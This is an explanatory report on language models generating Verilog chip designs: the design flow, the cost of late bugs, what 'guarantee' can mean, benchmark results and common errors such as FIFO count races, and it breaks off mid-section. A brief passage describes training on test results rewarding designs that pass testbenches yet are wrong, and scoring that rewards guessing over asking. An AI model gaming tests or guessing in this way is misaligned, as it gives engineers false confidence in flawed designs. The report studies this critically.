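# Whether language models can guarantee correct chip designs, and how engineers check and repair what they generate

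## How chip designs are specified, written and checked

A digital chip is an electronic circuit that stores numbers and computes new ones from them, more than a billion times a second in a fast processor. Engineers design it by writing code in a language such as Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog. The code describes which values the circuit stores and how they change, and software tools turn it into logic gates and then into a drawing that a factory can build from. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write this code as well. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, describe agents (language models that also run tools) that draft, simulate and debug part of a design within minutes. They argue that the main difficulty has shifted from producing a design, which is now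 quick, to knowing that it is correct.

A chip design is correct only relative to a specification, which states what the circuit must do. Most specifications are written in prose, with tables and diagrams. Chip companies want a guarantee that the design's code meets the specification. Whether anyone can give one depends a good deal on what they mean by "guarantee", and also on how a design gets from prose to silicon and what engineers can check along the way.

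### From specification to silicon

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of work, which starts with a specification. This covers what the chip does, how it connects to its surroundings, and the requirements for its speed, power use and size. Engineers then decide how to organise the chip internally and describe that organisation in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which defines what each stored value becomes at each tick of a clock. Designers normally work in RTL, and language models generate RTL for them.

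Software tools do most of the remaining work. A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them. It picks each gate from a library that the manufacturer supplies. Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on running these tools with language models, describes the steps: floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement sets each gate's exact position, clock-tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routing draws the metal connections. Engineers then send the finished layout to the factory as a file, a step called tape-out.

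Engineers check the design throughout this process. Some programs test whether the RTL and the netlist behave as they should. Others check that signals arrive in time and that the shapes in the layout obey the factory's rules. If a check fails, the team may have to return to an earlier step.

An AI agent has already carried out every step from written requirements to layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word requirements document for a small processor and had finished layouts 12 hours later. The document fixed the instruction set and the connections to memory, asked for a five-stage pipeline, and set a target clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz; the layouts reached 1.48. The agent checked its processor against Spike, an existing simulator of the same instruction set. In one comparison it found that after a jump the processor still carried out an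 instruction it should have skipped, a mistake that can be fixed at that stage by editing the design and running it again.

Checking continues after the chips come back from the factory. In *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026), students test power, clock and reset first, then the debugging port and software. Before tape-out, they also load the design onto a reprogrammable chip to try it with real peripherals, because a design whose subsystems all simulate correctly may still not work as a whole.

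### What a late mistake costs

Fixing a bug in a chip's gates means making the chip again, because the gates are physical and can't be patched like software. The factory prints the circuit onto silicon with photomasks, plates that block light in some places and let it through in others. According to SemiAnalysis' *Die Size And Reticle Conundrum*, each chip design needs its own set of masks, several dozen for a 5-nanometre design, and manufacturing then takes about ten weeks. A correction requires new masks for every layer it changes, and then manufacturing has to start again.

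In Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, the lithographer Harry Levinson estimated that a mask set for a highly complex logic chip costs $10 million to $20 million, on top of design costs that might reach hundreds of millions. That estimate applies to leading-edge processes; masks for older ones cost far less. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars and conclude that fixing a bug in production "is not an option".

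Faults cost even more once customers have the chips. Intel's 1994 annual report records a $475 million charge for replacing and writing off Pentium processors that had a flaw in their floating-point arithmetic. In 2011 Intel estimated $700 million for repairs and replacements, and about $300 million in lost revenue, after it found that some disk connections on a support chip could degrade over time. The Pentium flaw produced wrong answers, which is the kind of error this report covers, but the 2011 fault lay in the circuit's physical behaviour, and a perfect check of the RTL might well have missed it.

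Most projects need more than one attempt. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, 320 of whom worked on chips with fixed circuits. Of these 320, only 5% reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of repeat attempts, along with firmware, power, timing and other problems. The figures are self-reported, and Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, warns against attributing the decline to any single cause.

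This is why checking takes up so much of the work. It accounts for roughly half of project time, according to the survey, and Zheng and colleagues cite estimates of 60% to 70% of cost and schedule.

One large exception is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose internal connections its owner can reload. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that engineers can often roll back a bad FPGA revision much as they would a program.

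### Clocks, registers and simultaneity

A register is a small group of storage cells that holds one number. A clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and each change from 0 to 1 is a tick. In the designs discussed here, registers change only at a tick. Between ticks, the gates compute each register's next value from the registers' current values. The slowest chain of gates must settle before the next tick, which limits the clock rate.

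A program runs, more or less, one instruction after another. A circuit has no such order. All its gates work all the time, and at a tick all its registers change together. Verilog expresses this with the symbol `<=`, which here means "takes the value of, at the tick". Two lines are enough to show how far this is from ordinary programming:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) a <= b;
always @(posedge clk) b <= a;
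```

The phrase `always @(posedge clk)` means "at every tick". If `a` holds 0 and `b` holds 1, the two values swap at the next tick. In an ordinary program, the lines would run in order, so `a` would become 1 and `b` would then copy that 1. Cummings (2000), in *Nonblocking Assignments in Verilog Synthesis, Coding Styles That Kill!*, explains that the simulator reads every right-hand side at the start of the time step and updates the left-hand sides at the end. He shows that with the ordinary `=` in place of `<=`, the result depends on which line the simulator happens to run first, and both registers finish at 1 or both at 0.

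Cummings wrote that even very experienced Verilog designers do not fully understand how simulators schedule these assignments. Newcomers have a more basic version of this problem: they must turn a specification written one sentence after another into a circuit whose parts operate at the same time. *Reasoning Across Scales* (2026), a study of chip-design teaching, says that students at the RTL stage must learn, among other things, to express a specification as concurrent behaviour and trace the resulting signals.

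### A queue that holds four words

A queue, which hardware engineers call a FIFO (for "first in, first out"), is about the smallest design that includes all of this. ZipCPU's *Getting the basic FIFO right* (2017), a tutorial from a hardware-design blog, says that a designer needs a FIFO whenever one part of a system produces data at a different rate than another part consumes it. For instance, a computer can hand characters to a serial port much faster than the port can send them, so the FIFO holds the characters until the port can send them.

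Here is a specification for a queue with room for four words of eight bits each:

> After a reset the queue is empty, and from then on it holds up to four words and returns them in the order they arrived. At each clock tick, a write request adds one word unless the queue is full, and a read request removes the oldest word unless the queue is empty. The "full" output is on exactly when the queue holds four words, and the "empty" output is on exactly when it holds none.

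And here is a Verilog version of the kind that an engineer or a language model might write from it:

```verilog
module queue4 (
  input        clk, reset,
  input        write, read,
  input  [7:0] data_in,
  output [7:0] data_out,
  output       full, empty
);
  reg [7:0] mem [0:3];       // four slots for words
  reg [1:0] wr_ptr, rd_ptr;  // next slot to fill, slot of the oldest word
  reg [2:0] count;           // number of words in the queue

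  assign full     = (count == 4);
  assign empty    = (count == 0);
  assign data_out = mem[rd_ptr];

  always @(posedge clk) begin
    if (reset) begin
      wr_ptr <= 0;
      rd_ptr <= 0;
      count  <= 0;
    end else begin
      if (write && !full) begin
        mem[wr_ptr] <= data_in;
        wr_ptr      <= wr_ptr + 1;
        count       <= count + 1;
      end
      if (read && !empty) begin
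        rd_ptr <= rd_ptr + 1;
        count  <= count - 1;
      end
    end
  end
endmodule
```

The first lines name the wires that go in and out. The `reg` lines declare what the queue stores: the words, two pointers into the slots, and a count. Each pointer has two bits, so it runs from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0, which makes the four slots a ring. The count needs a third bit because it has five possible values, 0 to 4. The `assign` lines describe plain wiring with no memory. For example, the "full" output is on whenever the count is 4.

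Everything after `always` happens at a tick. The symbol `&&` means "and", and `!` means "not". If someone asks to write and the queue is not full, the new word goes into the next free slot, the write pointer moves on and the count goes up by one. If someone asks to read and the queue is not empty, the read pointer moves on and the count goes down by one. Four writes after a reset take the count from 0 to 4 and switch "full" on, and the queue ignores a fifth. Four reads then bring the words out in order and switch "empty" on. On a first reading, each clause of the specification seems to have a matching line in the code.

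### Simulation, formal checking and language models

Simulation is the most common way to check such code. A program computes the value of every signal at each tick, while a second piece of code, the testbench, feeds in chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The four writes and four reads above would make a reasonable first test. A pass is evidence only about the input sequences tested.

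Formal checking doesn't require engineers to choose test inputs. The tool analyzes the design mathematically, searching for any input sequence that breaks a stated rule. If it reaches a conclusion, it produces either a proof that no such sequence exists or a counterexample, which is a specific sequence that breaks the rule. YosysHQ's *Getting started*, a tutorial for an open-source formal checking tool, also uses a queue as its first example, and the first rule it checks is that the count never exceeds the number of slots. The search covers inputs that a designer would not think to try, and the engineer behind ZipCPU (2017) found bugs this way in a queue he had reused from project to project.

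A language model is trained on a very large body of text and source code to continue a piece of text, and it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the three sentences above, it can produce a module like `queue4` in seconds, and an agent built around it can also run a simulator and revise the code when a test fails. Zheng and colleagues state that the output of such models, including their reasoning, does not guarantee correctness, so they use simulators and formal tools to check it.

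### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A guarantee that a generated chip design is correct can mean any of three things, and people who disagree about whether it is possible often have different meanings in mind.

The most ambitious guarantee is that the generator will produce a correct design for every specification it receives, including designs nobody has examined yet. Engineers do not rely on such a guarantee even for conventional tools. A synthesis program follows fixed rules and does not have to interpret ordinary language, yet the standard flow still includes a check that the netlist behaves like the RTL it came from.

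A guarantee about the design is narrower. It means that a tool has proved that a particular piece of code matches a particular formal specification, which is written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning so that a program can check a design against it. The proof holds no matter who or what wrote the code, or how often that writer is wrong. Wang notes that even a complete proof applies only to a model of the circuit under stated assumptions, and does not establish that the specification is faithful or complete.

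That last matter requires a guarantee that the formal specification expresses what people wanted. Li and colleagues separate this from the proof when they state their aim. The formal contract "should faithfully capture the requirements", while the implementation "must be proved to satisfy the contract". Only the second can be proved, because it relates two formal objects, whereas the requirements exist in people's heads and in prose. Wang gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput", which may mean one transfer per tick in steady operation, a certain average under uneven traffic, or a limit on delay. If an assistant picks the wrong reading and writes both the design and the tests to fit it, the two will agree but the customer will get the wrong circuit.

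A requirement may also never have been written down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct and the formal properties pass. The failures come from interactions between hardware, software and power management that no team had written a rule for.

A queue can meet its specification and still not do what its user needs. A circuit that ignores every write obeys the rule that the count never exceeds four, and a formal tool would prove that it does. Designs can also differ in how they handle a write that arrives when the queue is full. The specification above has the queue refuse the write, while the queue in YosysHQ's tutorial overwrites its oldest word. A tool could prove either design correct against a specification written for it, but which one is wanted depends on the use. Losing the oldest sample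 may be better for live sound that has fallen behind, but losing part of a file on its way to a disk would corrupt it, so the sender has to wait until "full" goes off.

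## Why a language model's output carries no guarantee

A language model writes Verilog the same way it writes English. It starts with the text of the request and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate routine picks one token and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until the routine picks a token that marks the end.

Suppose the text so far is the specification of the four-word queue, followed by the design up to `assign full = (count ==`. A good model might assign a probability of 98% to `4` and 1% to `3`, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. These probabilities come from patterns in the training text and may reflect a good deal about how queues work, but no step in the procedure runs the circuit or compares it with the specification. If the routine picks `3`, the model continues from there, and the finished queue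 can't accept a fourth word.

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which often improves the answer. The model also produces this reasoning token by token, so the reasoning can contain the same kinds of mistakes.

### Better ways of choosing tokens

Engineers can adjust how the routine picks tokens. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used two common settings in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Nucleus sampling limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a fixed share of the probability, which they set at 95%. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include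 one that works.

At temperature zero, the routine always picks the most likely token, so the same request gives the same design every time, at least on the same hardware and software. This helps engineers who need to reproduce a result, but it doesn't make the result correct. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a wrong token, random sampling picks that token 60% of the time, while temperature zero picks it every time.

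A language model's probabilities are only a weak sign of correctness. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs for each of their test problems and compared ways of choosing one. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems, against 37.7% for a program picked at random. Ranking by total log-probability could do slightly worse than random choice. Choosing a program that passed the tests solved 77.5%.

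In grammar-constrained decoding, software removes every token that would break the language's grammar at each step, so the output always parses. But the grammar allows both `count == 3` and `count == 4`, even if only one is correct. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) generated ten designs for each of five hard benchmark tasks and fed the same inputs to all ten. Each task produced between four and nine different behaviours, and at most six of the ten designs passed the official check. Part of the problem was that the specifications left out details. A description of a divider may give the arithmetic but not what happens when someone divides by zero, or at which tick the answer becomes valid, so each new sample can fill those gaps differently.

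Developers also train models on test results. The model writes a design, a program runs tests on it, and training makes the model more likely to write designs that pass. This can improve a model a great deal, but it rewards passing the tests. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RealBench*, took GPT-4-Turbo designs that had passed an existing benchmark's testbenches and formally compared them with reference designs. Of these, 44.2% failed the comparison, although training on those testbenches would have rewarded them.

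Scoring also rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, guessing always gives the better expected score. When a specification doesn't say what a full queue should do with a new word, an engineer would probably want the model to ask, but a model that responds with a question instead of a design fails every test.

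### How errors add up over a long design

A small error rate per line matters more as designs grow. The RealBench designs come from open-source hardware: an SD card controller, encryption and decryption circuits, and a small processor. The benchmark's 60 modules average 241 lines, and its four complete systems average 3,537. Suppose a model gets each line right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. Then the chance that everything is right is

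- for an average module, 0.999^241, or about 79%;
- for an average system, 0.999^3537, or about 3%.

To get the whole system right 99% of the time, the model could afford only one wrong line in about 350,000.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which can make them too low or too high. Real errors often occur in groups, because a model that misreads one clause will write several wrong lines that follow from it. If wrong lines came in groups of five, the same average rate would leave about 95% of modules and half of the systems fully correct. An agent can also go back and fix what it wrote. But lines that are each right by themselves can still conflict. For example, one module may raise a signal a tick later than another is designed to read it. The 3% is therefore not a forecast for any actual model, but it does show why good results on short modules are weak evidence about whole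 systems.

### What a clean record can prove

Researchers usually report success as pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated designs passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n designs for a problem, counting the c that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k designs drawn from the n all fail, and the reported score is the average over all problems. If 3 designs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues note that the measure amounts to letting someone who already knows the tests pick the best attempt. An engineer can't tell from a high pass@5 which of the five designs to use, and a design that passes may still have errors the tests didn't find.

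A language model that makes no errors in testing may still make them later. If each trial has an error probability of p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So after n trials without an error, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a thousand trials, that limit is about 3 errors per thousand.

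Chip companies seem to want far more. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese Academy of Sciences project to automate processor design. Zhang, Wen and colleagues write that strict verification standards "fundamentally conflict with the probabilistic nature of LLMs". Their example is Intel's Pentium 4, which they say required 99.9999999999 accuracy in verification. If that figure is a percentage, it allows one error in a trillion, and supporting it would take about three trillion trials without an error.

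Zhang and colleagues' reference for this number leads to a paper on AlphaCode, a system that writes competition programs. The number probably comes from *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023), an earlier paper with several of the same authors. In it, Cheng, Jin and colleagues state that Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each on the Pentium 4, and they infer the required accuracy from that total of ten trillion instructions. They cite a 2001 paper by Bentley, an Intel engineer, but his *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* contains neither the requirement nor the total. His team had simulated about 238 billion clock cycles by tape-out, so the ten trillion instructions can't have come from those simulations. They might come from tests on finished chips, since AnandTech's *Intel's System Validation Labs* reported that Intel ran roughly a billion tests in those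 labs for every processor and chipset.

Whatever its source, the figure counts instructions that ran correctly, and a design with a serious bug can score as well as a correct one. Bentley describes a multiplication bug that random operands would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 tries. Ten trillion random multiplications would have had about a 1 in 50 million chance of triggering it. His team found it with formal tools, and he thought missing it could have led to a recall like that of the original Pentium.

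I'd be wrong to blame randomness alone for the conflict that Zhang and colleagues describe.

A language model's output carries no guarantee because no step in generating it establishes that the design meets its specification. This is true even at temperature zero, where the output is not random.

### Church's problem

Procedures with such a step are older than the microprocessor. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to construct a circuit automatically from a formal statement of how its outputs must relate to its inputs. Büchi and Landweber solved this problem in principle in 1969, although Zhang and colleagues call it unsolved. They treated the specification as a game in which, at each tick, an opponent chooses the inputs and the circuit responds with outputs. The circuit wins if the infinite sequence of moves satisfies the specification. One side always has a winning strategy that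 needs only finite memory, and an algorithm can find it. A winning strategy for the circuit can serve directly as the design, while one for the opponent means that no circuit can meet the specification.

The difficulty is how long it can take to build a circuit from a specification. Researchers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Böttger's bachelor's thesis, *Synthesizing Verifiable Code for Large Specifications Using Few-Shot Learning* (2023), gives the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together and each come on again and again. In the worst case, the time to build a circuit from such a formula is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing roughly like 2^(2^n). For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 10 it has 309 digits. Checking an existing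 design against the same formula can also take a long time in the worst case, but is usually much faster.

Böttger used this difference to try to build circuits that were too large for conventional synthesis tools, which could build small versions but ran out of time on larger ones. He gave language models correct small versions, asked them to write a larger one in Verilog, and checked the answers with a model checker, a formal checking tool. In some cases the models went several orders of magnitude beyond the synthesis tools. Their answers were too inconsistent to use unchecked, but he could use the checker to identify the correct ones.

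Cheng and colleagues generated a processor using only examples of inputs and correct outputs, had it manufactured, and ran Linux on it. They acknowledge that formal methods could guarantee full accuracy, but say they could not use these methods without a formal specification.

### Proofs that models must make mistakes

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that language models cannot avoid errors, using an argument that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. The proof starts with an endless list of models and a list of every possible question. It defines the right answer to the first question as anything other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second as anything other than the second model's, and so on. Every model in the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong on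 infinitely many questions.

This proof is valid, but it doesn't show much about chips. The right answers in the proof are chosen to make the models fail, and there is no reason to think that the specification of a queue or a processor works that way. The proof also gives no error rate, a point that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes in its title. Xu and colleagues say that their analysis does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach, and that their main theorem does not apply once a model has outside tools or knowledge. Büchi and Landweber's algorithm shows that a computer program can always be right at its own task even if it would fail at many others.

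Kalai and colleagues give a statistical argument instead. They turn a model into a judge of whether a text is valid: the judge says yes if the model gives the text more than a certain probability. They test this judge on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and prove that

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both are often small, so a model that has had only its first stage of training must produce errors where valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

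A correct circuit differs from a birthday because one can work out from the specification whether the circuit is correct. The bound does not determine how well a model might learn to do that. It also allows for models that never err, such as one that always answers "I don't know". What counts as an error depends on the definition used. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is a statement that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training text. By that definition, a correct design absent from those documents would count as a hallucination, and a buggy one found there would count as a fact. The 2025 theorem lets researchers define validity differently, for instance as meeting a specification.

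### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

Neither proof rules out a system that releases only correct designs. Such a system can run a checker on the model's output and release a design only if the checker proves that it meets the formal specification. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never approves a design that breaks the specification, every released design meets it, even if the model is right only once in fifty attempts. The model's error rate determines how long the search takes and whether it succeeds, but not whether the released design is correct. Some newer generators must supply the proof along with the design.

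When a checker sometimes approves wrong designs, the model's error rate affects what share of the approved designs are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 designs, of which 100 are correct, and the tests miss 5% of the wrong ones. The tests then approve the 100 correct designs and 45 wrong ones, so 31% of the approved designs are wrong. If the model had written 500 correct designs, the share would be about 5%. Generating more designs at the same error rate wouldn't change either percentage.

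A sound checker may still run out of time without an answer, and the system must then withhold the design. Its approval also covers only the rules it was given. Tan and colleagues used a model checker to check their generator's designs, but a language model had also written the assertions being checked, so they judged final correctness separately with the benchmarks' own tests and reference designs.

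### Human designers make mistakes too

All this applies to people as well. Intel's staff filed 7,855 logic bugs against the Pentium 4 before tape-out, in a design of somewhat more than a million lines. That is nearly eight bugs per thousand lines, a worse rate than the one wrong line per thousand in the calculation above, although a bug and a wrong line are not quite the same unit. Bentley reports a statistical study of the causes, in which the largest category, at 12.7%, was "goof": typing errors, careless copying, and cases where the designer relied on the tests to find the bugs. Miscommunication caused another 11.4%.

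Intel also checked its own designers' work rather than relying on them to be right. Simulation and other dynamic tests found 5,809 of the bugs, people reading the code found 1,554, and formal proof and various smaller efforts found the remaining 492. Bentley believed that about 20 of the bugs that formal proof caught would have escaped every other check before manufacture. A company needs the same kind of evidence for a language model's designs as it already needs for its staff's designs.

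Model-written designs still differ from engineers' designs in ways that affect how much checking they need. A second engineer may well notice something in the specification that the first one missed, whereas a second copy of the same model has the same training and is likely to repeat the first copy's misreading. Engineers can also ask the customer what an unclear sentence means, but training a model mainly on test scores does little to encourage it to ask. Models also write designs much faster than people do, so a team that doesn't expand its checking capacity will have more unchecked code.

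## What mistakes generated designs contain, and how often

Models now pass nearly all the short design exercises that researchers once used to test them. They fail much more often on designs of realistic length, where their mistakes are also harder to spot.

### Short problems

Researchers usually test models on three collections of small, self-contained problems. VerilogEval has 156 problems, from single wires to state machines, and RTLLM has 50. Jin and colleagues found that reference answers average about 16 lines in VerilogEval and about 46 in RTLLM. ChipBench, from 2026, draws on parts of open-source processors and on competition problems. Each problem comes with a specification and a testbench that an answer must pass.

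Li and colleagues reviewed all three collections and excluded 26 problems with faulty specifications or tests. With one call per problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 198 of the remaining 210, and Gemini 4 Argon passed 200.

The models may have memorised some of these answers. VerilogEval has been public since 2023, and Li and colleagues think memorisation partly explains the high scores. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from late 2024 for memorisation by measuring the probability each model gave to the least expected tokens of a reference answer. A model that has already seen an answer tends to give higher probabilities even to its unusual parts. The models gave consistently higher probabilities to RTLLM's answers than to a set of chip designs by hobbyists, students and engineers, but this may also be because textbook circuits are easier to predict.

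In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reworded the specifications without changing their meaning. GPT-5.4 then failed two of the 50 RTLLM problems that it had passed before, but its overall score rose slightly. The model evidently didn't depend on the exact wording, although it could still recognise a familiar circuit from a new description. Memorisation probably accounts for some of the 95%, but neither test shows how much.

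CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) is a harder benchmark, with tasks written by engineers that include changing and debugging existing code. *CKTFORMALIZER* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 168 of these tasks. With a single call per task, the model's code compiled for 98.8% of them but passed simulation for only 50.0%.

Scores rise a lot when the model can revise its code after failed tests. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 in such a repair loop on 92 CVDP tasks. Its designs passed on 89 tasks in each of two runs and 88 in a third, although a few of the passing designs later proved wrong. In one run, 59 of the 92 had passed before any repair.

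### Larger designs

RTL-BenchLS includes single modules and whole projects, such as processors and display controllers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 74.2% of the single modules correctly from their specifications. Models did fairly well on modules under 100 lines, but their scores dropped quickly above 200 lines.

On 50 whole projects, the same model passed 20.8% of the testpoints. A testpoint is one complete testbench or a formal check of an important part, so this figure is not the share of projects that were fully correct. That share was close to zero for many of the models tested, which is roughly what one would expect from the module scores. One display controller's specification requires 15 modules. If a model got each right with probability 0.742, independently of the others, it would get all 15 right about 1% of the time.

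In Jin and colleagues' 2025 RealBench results, OpenAI's o1-preview got 13.3% of the modules right and none of the complete systems. In *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (2026), Lyu, Huang and colleagues measured 16.0% on the modules for GPT-5 working alone and 45.0% for their own agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent splits a long specification into sections, writes each piece of code from only the sections that concern it, and then debugs the result.

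NotSoTiny removes one module from a real design and tests whether a model can recreate it from the surrounding code, without a specification. The best of 11 open models, Qwen3-Coder, produced valid Verilog for 86.8% of the 1,114 tasks, but only 23.4% of its modules were formally equivalent to the originals. Some of the rest may have been reasonable but differed in a detail that the surrounding code didn't determine.

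All these figures probably understate what the strongest models could do in late 2026. Qwen3-Coder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from 2025. Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to grade some answers, but the strongest model they tested was the older GPT-5.6 Sol. They also stopped agents after 30 or 60 minutes, whereas Krishna and colleagues' agent worked on its processor design for 12 hours.

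A large codebase is also less of an obstacle when only a small part of it has to change. The loop built by Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues passed 73 of 75 CVDP tasks set inside public projects with a median of about 17,000 lines. Most of these tasks were bug fixes, so nearly all of the design already existed and worked.

### Interfaces, widths and resets

Many errors in larger designs occur where modules connect. Lyu and colleagues found that models given long specifications miss constraints on the interface. The models refer to signals that don't exist, or declare ports that don't match the connecting module. Accuracy fell as the number of input and output signals rose. In one ChipArc repair record, the design lacked an output port that the test program needed. After the model added the port, the design ran further but failed a different check.

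Modules that contain other modules are particularly hard. Of RealBench's purely combinational circuits, which have no registers, o1-preview got a third right when they contained no other modules and 6.9% right when they did.

Wrong bit widths are easier to miss because Verilog allows them. Suppose a model gives the four-word queue a two-bit count instead of a three-bit one:

```verilog
reg [1:0] count;   // can hold only 0 to 3
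```

The code still compiles, but after the fourth write the count goes from 3 back to 0, so "full" never comes on and "empty" comes on while the queue holds four words. Xiong and colleagues give a simpler case in which a design adds an 8-bit number to a 16-bit number and keeps an 8-bit result, so Verilog would silently drop the upper bits.

Resets cause trouble of another kind. A synchronous reset takes effect at the next clock tick, while an asynchronous one takes effect immediately, even if the clock isn't running. In Verilog the difference is a few words:

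```verilog
always @(posedge clk)                    // synchronous
always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)   // asynchronous
```

The queue uses the first form, which resets only on a clock tick. If a chip turns reset on and off again before its clock starts, the queue doesn't reset and begins with whatever values its registers had at power-up. A test that holds reset on for a few ticks of a running clock won't reveal this, because both forms end up with the same values.

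The queue's specification has only the words "after a reset", which leave the choice of reset open. The specification of a serial receiver in RTL-BenchLS requires an asynchronous reset that is active when the signal is 0 instead of 1. A receiver that copied the queue's reset would get both details wrong.

### Timing and parallel behaviour

A design for the same receiver can easily be off by one. In the specification, each bit lasts one tick longer than the number in a settings register, so if the register holds 9, a bit lasts 10 ticks. A design that waits 9 ticks reads the first few bits correctly, but gets further ahead with each one and reads the wrong bit before the end of the byte. With a setting of 999, the same mistake would cause no errors within a byte, so whether a test finds it depends on the setting the test uses.

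The four-word queue shown earlier has a worse mistake, which comes from reading hardware code as if it were an ordinary program. Two of its lines change the count:

```verilog
count <= count + 1;   // when a word goes in
count <= count - 1;   // when a word comes out
```

If a write and a read arrive at the same tick, and the queue is neither full nor empty, the line that adds one to the count and the line that subtracts one both run. In Verilog, both lines read the old count and the second overrides the first, so the count goes down by one. It should stay the same, since one word came in and one went out, and in an ordinary program it would. A queue that held two words still holds two, but its count is now 1, so after one more read "empty" comes on with a word still inside.

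Four writes followed by four reads never trigger this bug, because no write happens at the same time as a read. The design needs a single assignment that accounts for both requests.

Li and colleagues attribute such errors to a mismatch between how models write code, one token at a time, and how hardware runs, in parallel. That can't be the whole explanation, because engineers also write their code from top to bottom. Training data may matter as much. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-FSM* that models have far less hardware code to learn from than Python or C++.

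### State machines

A finite-state machine is a circuit that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its inputs. Most controllers contain one. The designer has to decide what the machine does in every state for every input, including combinations that rarely occur.

Kimi K3 missed a case when it wrote an encryption circuit for the ChipArc benchmark. After finishing a job, the circuit waited for its start signal to turn off before returning to idle. If a new one-tick start pulse arrived during that wait, the circuit ignored it and kept reporting that it was done. The design passed the benchmark's tests because they always left several ticks between jobs. A formal verification tool found a twelve-step sequence that triggered the problem, and changing eight lines fixed it. A bit-pattern detector generated for a ChipBench problem also passed the official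 tests, even though it ignored the first bit after a reset.

Larger state machines have more places for such mistakes. Wu and colleagues used a program to generate 1,000 state machines, had GPT-5 describe each one in words, and asked 18 models to turn the descriptions into SystemVerilog. A design passed only if its outputs matched the reference at every clock tick of the test.

| Number of states | Average number of transitions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of 18 models |
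|---|---|---|---|
| 4–14 | 12 | 95.5% | 65.2% |
| 14–27 | 32 | 79.3% | 41.2% |
| 27–59 | 65 | 70.0% | 21.5% |

Each transition is another chance for error, as each line of code is, so scores inevitably fall somewhat as machines get larger. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 were equally reliable on every transition, then based on its score on the smallest machines, it would score about 88% on the middle group and 78% on the largest. It scored lower on both, so it seems to be slightly less reliable on each transition when there are more of them. Wu and colleagues read a sample of failed designs and found missing transitions, extra transitions, and designs that left a state too early or too late.

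Other studies found similar weaknesses. According to Li and colleagues, *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design* (2026) found that accuracy drops sharply on control logic, and *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2026) found a sharp drop on behaviour that spans several clock cycles. In RealBench, o1-preview correctly generated half of the stand-alone modules that had registers but no state machine, and none of those that had both.

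### Which errors newer models still make

Short designs now rarely fail to compile. On the same CVDP problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled 98.8% of the time, while code from CodeV, an older and much smaller model trained for Verilog, compiled 50.0% of the time. Longer designs still often fail. GPT-5 produced valid syntax for only 31.6% of RealBench's modules, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that compilation failures were prominent when models wrote whole projects. Mismatched interfaces probably follow the same pattern, since tools reject many of them before simulation starts.

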